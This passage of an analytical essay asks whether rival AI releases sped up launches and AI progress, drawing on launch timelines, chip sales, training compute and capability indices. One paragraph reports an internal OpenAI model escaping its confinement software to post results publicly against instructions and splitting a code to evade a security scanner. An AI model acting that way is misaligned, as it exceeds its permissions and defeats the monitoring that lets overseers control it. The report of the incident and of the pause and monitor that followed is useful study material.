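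OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages too. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first, in early September, and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic and Google also withheld their models' most powerful cybersecurity features from general sale, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Holding back puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its main competitors are doing the same.

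A case from inside OpenAI is stronger evidence of voluntary delay. In the first half of 2026, the company gave some staff a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a hole in the software that confined it and then posted them on a public website. In another, it split a password-like code into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI's existing tests had caught neither problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use, built new tests from these incidents, added a monitor that could stop the model midway, and then restored limited access. OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted. Because the model was not yet for sale, the company lost research time but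 no customers.

Anthropic went further in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters expect it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

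## Launch dates after Gemini 3 and Kimi K3

OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, ten days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks before the memo and had overtaken OpenAI on many tests. This is the best-documented case of a company changing a launch date in response to a rival, because the memo leaked, executives answered questions about the timing, and outside customers had already used the model. Competition may have brought the launch forward by up to 20 days, but OpenAI had almost certainly begun building GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 came out.

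### The memo of 1 December

| Date, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August | Latest date covered by GPT-5.2's training data |
| 12 November | OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 |
| Mid-November | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| About 20 November or earlier | Outside customers begin testing GPT-5.2 |
| 1 December | Altman declares a code red and promises a new model the following week |
| 9 December | Launch date that The Verge had reported in advance |
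| 11 December | OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 |

Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Information, which first reported the memo, said the agents were for shopping and health and the delay also covered Pulse, a personal assistant. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also paused work on the video app Sora 2 and on AGI. Because OpenAI exists to build AGI, he more likely gave the longer-term research a lower priority than stopped it completely.

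*OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT from other projects, though the amounts aren't public. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before to make staff drop lesser tasks and concentrate on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). The phrase "code red" is therefore weak evidence that managers were unusually alarmed.

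OpenAI also had reasons for concern besides Gemini 3. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, before the new model came out, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ as Rivals Surge Ahead in the AI Race*. Much of that growth followed new features such as image generation. A week before the code red, Altman had warned staff to expect "rough vibes" because of Google's revival, Goldman reports. OpenAI might have put more people on ChatGPT that winter even if Gemini 3 had disappointed.

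### How far the launch moved

Okemwa (2025), in *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*, quotes a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the release forward to 9 December because of pressure from competitors. OpenAI launched it on 11 December, which would be 20 days early if the original date was 31 December. The original date was more likely around 18 December, a shift of about a week, because few companies launch a major product between Christmas and New Year.

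OpenAI executives told reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, because the company had several models in development at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the company had been building the model "for many months". She said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular".

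Simo's account of the development and The Verge's account of the date can both be true, since a company can work on a model for months and change the launch date at the end. But they conflict over why OpenAI launched that week. Simo had a motive to deny a rush, because OpenAI faced several lawsuits and criticism for releasing models too quickly. The Verge relied on unnamed sources, but it published before the launch and was within two days of the actual date, so those sources evidently knew something about the schedule.

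Altman's memo supports part of Simo's account. On 1 December he promised staff a new reasoning model the following week and said it already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI had therefore chosen the launch week by the time he moved people onto ChatGPT, so those people could have helped only with final preparations. If Gemini 3 changed the launch date, it did so before the code red.

The best evidence of when OpenAI finished GPT-5.2 comes from the customers who tested it. OpenAI said that companies including Notion, Box, Shopify and Zoom had used the model for "several weeks" before the launch, and Kahn points out that OpenAI must then have completed it before the code red. Three weeks before the launch was 20 November, only days after Gemini 3 came out, and four weeks before was 13 November, probably before Gemini 3's release. If testing began on either date, OpenAI did not have time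 to train the model in response to Gemini 3.

The training data fits this but is weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, while the cutoff for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 was September 2024 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*). OpenAI had evidently done substantial new training rather than just make a few hurried adjustments to GPT-5.1. But a company can train a model in November on data collected up to August, so the cutoff alone doesn't show that the work predated Gemini 3.

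### What the earlier launch cost

Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.2 so that they could improve it, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. If they were right that it needed more work, the public got a slightly worse model sooner and the improvements came in a later version, so the time gained would be less than the change in launch date suggests. Users would still have benefited, because GPT-5.2 was a clear advance. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, it matched or beat human experts on 70.9 percent of tasks, compared with 38.8 percent for GPT-5 and 53.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

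OpenAI delayed other projects so it could do more work on ChatGPT. Postponing advertising also postponed income while the company was trying to raise another $100 billion and had signed deals worth $1.4 trillion. Simo had nothing to announce about advertising on the day GPT-5.2 launched. OpenAI also moved its "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026, but Simo attributed this to the difficulty of telling teenagers from adults, so the code red probably didn't cause that delay.

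The code red may also have slowed research. Autonomous agents are a research problem as well as a product, and if Altman did pause some work on AGI, OpenAI delayed work that was closer to the frontier than the ChatGPT improvements it prioritised. The Google team that put other projects aside for Bard faced the same trade-off. The size of the delay depends on how many researchers moved and for how long, and OpenAI has not published either figure.

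### OpenAI's releases after DeepSeek-R1

Altman had talked about changing launch dates once before. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, he wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Four days later the company launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

DeepSeek-R1 had no visible effect on the release date of OpenAI's o3-mini. When OpenAI announced o3-mini on 20 December 2024, Altman said it would come out around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, he wrote that the company had finished the model and would release it in about two weeks. It came out exactly two weeks later, on 31 January. OpenAI might have let the date slip, though, if DeepSeek had released nothing.

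R1 probably sped up some smaller changes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that R1 forced other laboratories to show users their models' reasoning and to release various models and features sooner. R1 displayed its reasoning, while OpenAI had kept most of its models' reasoning hidden. OpenAI could change this quickly because its models already produced the reasoning text, and it only had to change what users saw.

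A slower response came on 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Taboga counts them as part of the American response to DeepSeek, along with Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models. Gemma is a poor example, because Google released the first version in February 2024, eleven months before R1. gpt-oss is a better one, because OpenAI reversed a policy of several years and had 197 days after R1 to plan and train the models. But OpenAI designed gpt-oss to run on modest hardware, including home computers, so the release gave more people access to existing abilities without advancing the frontier.

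### New models within days of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, challenged American companies' best models more directly. In blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for designing web pages and apps, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. Eight days after K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the index. Google also introduced new models, including the fast and efficient Gemini 3.6 Flash.

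| Date, 2026 | Event | Days before or after K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 before |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | 37 before |
| 30 June | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 before |
| 8 July | An unannounced Claude model appears in a code editor | 8 before |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 | Release |
| 19 July | Alibaba previews Qwen3.8-Max | 3 after |
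| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | 8 after |

Anthropic could not have trained and tested Opus 5 in the eight days after K3's release, so K3 could have changed only its launch date. In a leak on 8 July, programmers briefly saw a model called Claude Honeycomb EAP in the menu of Cursor, an AI code editor. Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (2026), last updated the day before K3 came out, judged that the model was probably Opus 5 and discussed rumours of a launch by the end of July. If both guesses were right, K3 brought the launch forward by a week at most.

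Both guesses are weakly supported. Valletta Software inferred the model's identity mainly from how much text it could take in at once, and the end-of-July date was one person's reading of the leak. Anthropic's documents support the general picture but don't settle the dates. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes giving early versions to staff and outside users before the launch. About two dozen customers also supplied comments for Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, but they may have started testing the model only after K3 came out. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in February 2026, selected customers had received it only "days" earlier, according to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026).

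The timing of Anthropic's earlier releases makes a large change in the date less likely. Its previous models came out 12 and then 21 days apart, and Opus 5 followed Sonnet 5 after 24 days, the longest of the three gaps. Anthropic also had its own reason to launch in late July. It lacked the computing capacity to meet demand for Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, and was due to stop including it in ordinary subscriptions on 19 July. Opus 5 performed nearly as well at half the price, so it gave those subscribers a replacement.

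With releases this frequent, some will follow a rival's launch by chance. For 24 of the 57 days between 28 May and 24 July (42 percent), an Anthropic release followed within eight days. If three companies each kept up that pace independently, there would be about an 80 percent chance that at least one released something within eight days after a randomly chosen date. A quick release after K3 is therefore very weak evidence of a response.

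Alibaba's timing looks more like a response to a rival. Three days after K3 launched, Alibaba presented an early version of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to release the weights, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Alibaba may have shown the model unfinished because it was hurrying to answer K3. But it had invested in Moonshot and may have known about K3 in advance, which would have given it more than three days to prepare.

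### Do laboratories hold models in reserve?

Taboga reports speculation that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor pulls ahead. Taboga writes that the releases after K3 would fit this strategy, but "no public evidence confirms it". The releases would fit equally well if companies simply launched each model as soon as its tests ended.

Laboratories have unreleased models stronger than their public ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that selected customers were trying a model more capable than any Anthropic had released. The model was Mythos. According to *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a commentary on K3, Anthropic had finished the main stage of its training in February but did not release Fable 5, the public version, until June. OpenAI's testers likewise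 had GPT-5.6 for two months before its limited release.

Anthropic held Mythos back because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it first to companies that maintain important software so they could fix the flaws. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's release at the US government's request. Neither of these known reasons involves saving a model for the right moment. Both companies also gave up sales while they waited, which makes a competitive motive less likely.

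Anthropic's behaviour after K3 also counts against the simplest version of the reserve theory. Its strongest model for cybersecurity was Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. If Anthropic had been saving its best work to answer a competitor, K3 was an obvious occasion to release Mythos 5 more widely. Instead, it launched Opus 5, which it said was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic can't have held Opus 5 back for long, either, because the model's training data ran to May 2026, at most 12 weeks before the launch, and part of that time was needed for further training and tests.

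A company with a finished model can still choose the day, or even the hour, to launch it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, 20 minutes after Anthropic announced Opus 4.6, according to *Kimi K2 vs Claude Opus vs GPT-5 Coding 2026*. OpenAI must have had the model and the announcement ready. It may have been waiting for Anthropic, or both companies may have picked the same day.

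To show that a company keeps finished models in reserve, someone would need the date a model passed its last test, the launch date the company had planned at that point, and a document explaining the wait. The test date could come from testers' records, but the planned launch date and the document would have to come from inside the company, through a leak or a lawsuit.

*Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that K3 will make long waits harder to justify. If anyone can download a model with similar abilities a few months later, restricting access gives defenders less time and hurts the careful company more. The argument is sensible, but developers' decisions don't yet support it. After K3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages and Anthropic paused general releases.

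### Moving a launch and moving a discovery

A rival's release can easily shorten the time between when a company finishes a model and when it launches it. The release can lead the company to finish a model earlier only if researchers work faster or better as a result, and that effect takes much longer to show up.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days and launches each one 60 days later. In response to a rival's release, it permanently cuts the wait to 40 days. The public then gets every model 20 days earlier, but researchers finish each model on the same day as before, and later launches are still 90 days apart. The company can make the same cut only twice more before there is no wait left. Earlier launches can therefore produce a one-off jump in the abilities available to the public, but not a lasting rise in the rate of progress.

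An earlier launch still matters to people outside the company, since a scientist or hacker who needs GPT-5.2 gets it up to 20 days sooner. OpenAI's own researchers gain nothing directly, because they can use a model before it goes on sale, as Anthropic's staff did with Opus 5. An earlier launch speeds up the next discovery only if it brings in something the laboratory lacked, such as money or information.

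Launching a model early usually brings in only modest extra revenue. OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025, or about $27 million a day. If GPT-5.2 raised that by 10 percent, launching it 20 days early would bring in about $55 million, less than a thousandth of the $100 billion that OpenAI hoped to raise. The effect on investors could be much larger. A company that seems to be losing may fail to raise money at all, and a well-timed launch could prevent that.

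Users' questions, corrections and signs of satisfaction also help a company train its next model, and Taboga points out that competitors can't buy or easily reproduce this data. OpenAI was already collecting feedback from some 800 million weekly users, so an extra 20 days of data would help most if the new model attempted tasks that the old one could not. The data would also have to arrive before OpenAI settled how to train its next model.

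Competitors may learn more from an early launch than the company that launches. They can put questions to the new model and train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied that K3's training included such data. If distillation works well, a leader that launches earlier also lets its followers start copying earlier.

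On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, said this was too short a time to collect the answers, train a model and release it. Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models, which had been public for longer.

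Distillation also has limits on long tasks. Taboga explains that a distilled model is trained on situations its teacher encountered, so once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has no example of how to recover. If the chance of such a mistake is ε at each step, the chance of at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. A 1 percent chance per step becomes 63 percent over 100 steps. Followers who rely on copied answers may therefore catch up on short tests sooner than on long projects.

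An early launch can even slow research, because chips used to answer users' questions can't train the next model at the same time. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model. A lab in that position must either turn customers away or take computing power from its researchers.

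## Did AI progress itself speed up?

Rival releases led companies to move staff, budgets and launch dates, but these changes sped up AI progress only if capabilities arrived sooner than they otherwise would have. Researchers track four measures that could show this: how often developers release models, how much computing power the largest training runs use, how many AI chips are sold worldwide, and how well the best models do on tests. A response to ChatGPT or DeepSeek-R1 would appear in each measure after a different delay.

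| Series | Earliest a response could show | Data from before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Days, if a model is already finished | None |
| Chip sales | About half a year | Published growth rates start in 2023 |
| Largest training runs | Half a year for new chips or 1–2 years for a new data center, plus months of training | From 2020 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Months for a new method, a year or more for extra computing power | One model |
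| METR time horizons | The same | Three models |

One or three models from before ChatGPT are too few to estimate a reliable growth rate, so nobody can directly measure whether capabilities grew faster after its release. More models predate R1, but testing for a speedup after R1 has other problems.

### Releases and training runs

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts major releases by five developers from the start of 2023 to June 2026.

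| Developer | Releases since the start of 2023 | In the latest four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

Together they released 17 models in the latest four quarters, compared with about 11 a year before that. Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled over the period and OpenAI's more than doubled, while Google's stayed flat until the spring of 2026 and DeepSeek's hardly changed. If R1 had led every company to release models faster, the increase should have been broader, though companies may have responded in different ways.

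The totals depend on what counts as a major release. SwiftAlerts leaves out minor updates but includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which another analyst might call minor. It lists no Meta release after Llama 4, although Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. Each yearly rate also covers the previous four quarters, so a sudden increase in January 2025 would look like a gradual rise over that year. And a developer could triple its release cadence without making faster progress, by releasing six models a year that each gain 2 points instead of two that each gain 6.

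Analysts estimate the computing power used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of their capacity used. Epoch AI estimates that 1,000 H100 chips running for two months at 30 percent of capacity perform around 10²⁴ calculations. The largest training run with a known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 500 times as many. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six.

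A single growth rate therefore describes the years before and after both releases fairly well, but it could still miss a sizeable change. Over two years, fourfold annual growth multiplies computing power by 16, while sixfold growth multiplies it by 36. Secrecy can also distort the trend, because growth appears to slow if the developer of the largest training run stops publishing its size, and a single later disclosure makes it appear to jump. Estimates will also understate recent growth if they leave out reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, because developers of reasoning models spend much more on it than before.

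### The chip surge of 2023

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. It measures the chips' computing power in H100 equivalents. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

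This is the largest change in any of the series, and its timing fits a response to ChatGPT, since Nvidia's sales first jumped about half a year after the release. But the H100 was also new, and it does roughly three times as many calculations per second as the A100, the chip it replaced. If customers had switched from A100s to H100s and bought the same number of chips, the computing power sold would have roughly tripled, and only a further doubling would have required larger orders. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster.

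Confusing sales with the world's total stock of chips can also produce a false break. Suppose, for simplicity, that there were no AI chips before 2022 and that none wear out:

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 times | 7 | 7 times |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5 times | 22 | 3.1 times |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5 times | 59.5 | 2.7 times |

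The stock grows more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, even though sales growth is the same in both years. Someone looking only at the stock might conclude that buyers lost interest in 2025.

No second surge followed R1. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth slowed further after 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. R1 could still have raised orders without raising sales, if chip makers were already selling all they could produce. It could also have prevented a sharper slowdown.

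### Two measures of capability

Individual tests make poor long-run measures, because a test that was hard for models in 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests on one scale. Results from models evaluated on both an older test and a newer one show how much harder the newer one is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematics questions. A model's chance of answering a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ converts a(θ − b) into a probability, which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty.

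The Capabilities Index fixes GPT-5 at 150 points. GPT-6 Astra, released thirteen months later, scored 166 in September 2026, so the frontier rose by about 15 points a year. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 that month, but Epoch AI listed it at 166 in October. The model hadn't changed, so the extra 2 points must have come from new or revised test results. At 15 points a year, 2 points equal about seven weeks of progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those two models led the index in November, but on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, neither met its standard for an employee.

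METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first complete a set of timed tasks, mostly in software. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth "may have accelerated in 2024", before R1's release. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that progress was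 still rapid in November 2026 but becoming harder to measure.

Some of this apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks used to measure it. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new set lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend between them steeper. The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's new tasks, the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February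 2025. Frontier models therefore passed through the easier range just before and around R1's release, when growth seemed to speed up.

That can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast afterwards. A year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of roughly 100 days outside the easy stretch. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, though. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that spans about a year of growth at that rate. The overall trend is more robust than any single model's score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent.

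### Testing for a trend break

A trend-break test fits one line to the data before an event and another to the data after it, then asks whether the slopes differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the best model each quarter gets these scores on a capability index:

| | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter | Slope, points per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 100 | 102 | 110 | 112 | 4.4 |
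| After the event | 116 | 120 | 130 | 134 | 6.4 |

Progress looks 45 percent faster after the event. But the scores fall up to 1.8 points from the fitted lines, less than the 2-point revision to Fable 5.1. The slopes differ by 2.0 points a quarter. With eight scores and four fitted numbers (a starting level and a slope for each line), the standard error of that difference is 1.2. The 95 percent interval is 2.0 ± 2.8 × 1.2, which runs from 1.3 points a quarter slower to 5.3 faster. The data are consistent with a large acceleration, no change, or a modest slowdown.

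With the same noise, six quarters of data before and after a release would usually be enough to detect a difference this large. For R1, however, that window runs from mid-2023 to mid-2026, which also includes the first reasoning models, the chip surge and AI tools that write much of the leading developers' code.

Having only two events also makes it hard to tell a response from a coincidence. There are sixteen quarters from ChatGPT's release to September 2026. If we allow a year for a response to appear, eight of them fall within a year after the release of ChatGPT or R1. A break in a randomly chosen quarter would therefore have an even chance of seeming to support the theory that rival breakthroughs speed up AI. Allowing two years for new data centers would make a false match even more likely.

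In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more demanding test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest described the data best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast. Frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI also filled in the days between record scores, and its conclusion held. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

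The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on these conditions in training, and only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on messier work may be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that such trends imply task lengths 33 and 41 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data at 80 percent success.

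OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, show a more recent acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) covers 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The paper's measure of prediction error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A change that large is unlikely to be noise, though few of the 13 models came out after February 2026. The acceleration came thirteen months after R1, so R1 could have contributed, but so could anything else OpenAI learned or bought in the meantime.

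### Why capabilities grew faster after 2024

Reasoning models are the best-supported explanation for the first speed-up. Epoch AI cautions that developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so the label "reasoning" covers several changes. R1 cannot have started the speed-up, because OpenAI released o1-preview four months earlier, in September 2024, but it may have helped the method spread to other developers. If a rival breakthrough mattered here, o1 is the stronger candidate, because it showed other developers what to aim for.

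Greater spending on chips could explain faster progress in 2024, but only with a delay. Chips delivered in late 2023 would have trained models in 2024, and reinforcement learning needs a great many chips. A sudden rise in spending in 2024 can't be the explanation, because computing power sold grew more slowly that year than in 2023. The most plausible way ChatGPT could have advanced the frontier is by raising demand for chips, so that developers then had enough to make reasoning models work. This is hard to test, because OpenAI might have developed o1 with fewer chips, and Nvidia would have sold many H100s without ChatGPT.

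AI tools that help researchers became a serious explanation for faster progress only later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's staff and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

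Outsiders can't check that 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The shape of the change is also debatable. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the published graph and finds that a one-off jump with the Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the scores quite well. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

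Economic models of research distinguish between researchers putting in more effort and progress becoming easier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example when reinforcement learning began to work well. A rival's release can increase effort within months, but it makes progress easier only if competitors learn something from it, as they could from R1. However, most of the measured speed-up either began before R1 or came from research tools that companies were already developing.

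### Are early gains paid back later?

Even if a rival's release speeds up progress, later progress may be slower as a result. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the use of people's ratings to train chatbots, made similar arguments in two 2023 posts. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that avoiding RLHF would at best have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he defended publishing information about what models can do, even if this attracts investment.

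The argument depends on gains that developers can make only once. Training a chatbot on human ratings is cheap and improves it a lot, but after one company has done it, that improvement has already been found. Room to invest more can also run out. If a company's largest training run uses 10 percent of its computing power, the company can double the run's size only three times before it needs more chips. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that giving training a larger share of computing power could keep runs growing fivefold a year for only another year or two. Todd makes the same point about Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, arguing that an unusually large increase in training compute brings capabilities sooner, but at a pace the company can't sustain.

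Suppose AI would otherwise gain 12 points a year, so that one point equals a month of progress, and a rival's release adds 3 points in the first year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the early progress is repaid | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Lead over the original path at year end | 3 months | 1 month | None |
| Gain if later progress is unaffected | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Lead over the original path at year end | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

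The strongest reply is that a later slowdown doesn't restore lost preparation time. In both cases, systems reach the 15-point level after 12 months instead of 15. A regulator or hospital that needed all 15 months to prepare has lost three of them, and slower progress in the third year comes too late to help. Someone who shares Christiano's view could answer that extra time is worth more later, when researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones, but this holds only if the slowdown comes before the dangerous systems do.

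The surge in investment may also never be offset by a later shortfall. Revenue from chatbots has since helped pay for more chips and data centers, and TSMC's extra packaging lines remained after the shortage ended. Chip growth slowed from sixfold to 2.5 times a year, but sales kept growing from a much higher level. The surge would be offset only if sales fell below the path they would have taken without ChatGPT, and hyperscalers' rising budgets suggest the opposite. Christiano's argument is more convincing for easy improvements and hurried launches, such as GPT-5.2's, than for lasting investment.

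### A six-week delay worth two or three days

A company can delay training a model without much changing when AI capabilities arrive. Anthropic decided to delay training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI development to estimate the effect, and found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

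The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Only the pretraining run waits. Research and smaller experiments continue.
- The wait lasts six weeks, although Anthropic said "at least" six.
- AI does a growing share of AI research, so better models speed up the work on their successors.

The result depends mostly on the first assumption. A run that starts six weeks late can use six more weeks of discoveries, so it produces a more capable AI than it would have on the original date. If those discoveries add almost six weeks of progress, there is almost no net delay. If Anthropic also had to stop its experiments, the delay would be much closer to six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and nobody can yet check a forecast about capabilities that don't exist.

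Shorter waits can matter more if they slow research itself. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays grow because researchers get each model late, which holds up their work on the next one.

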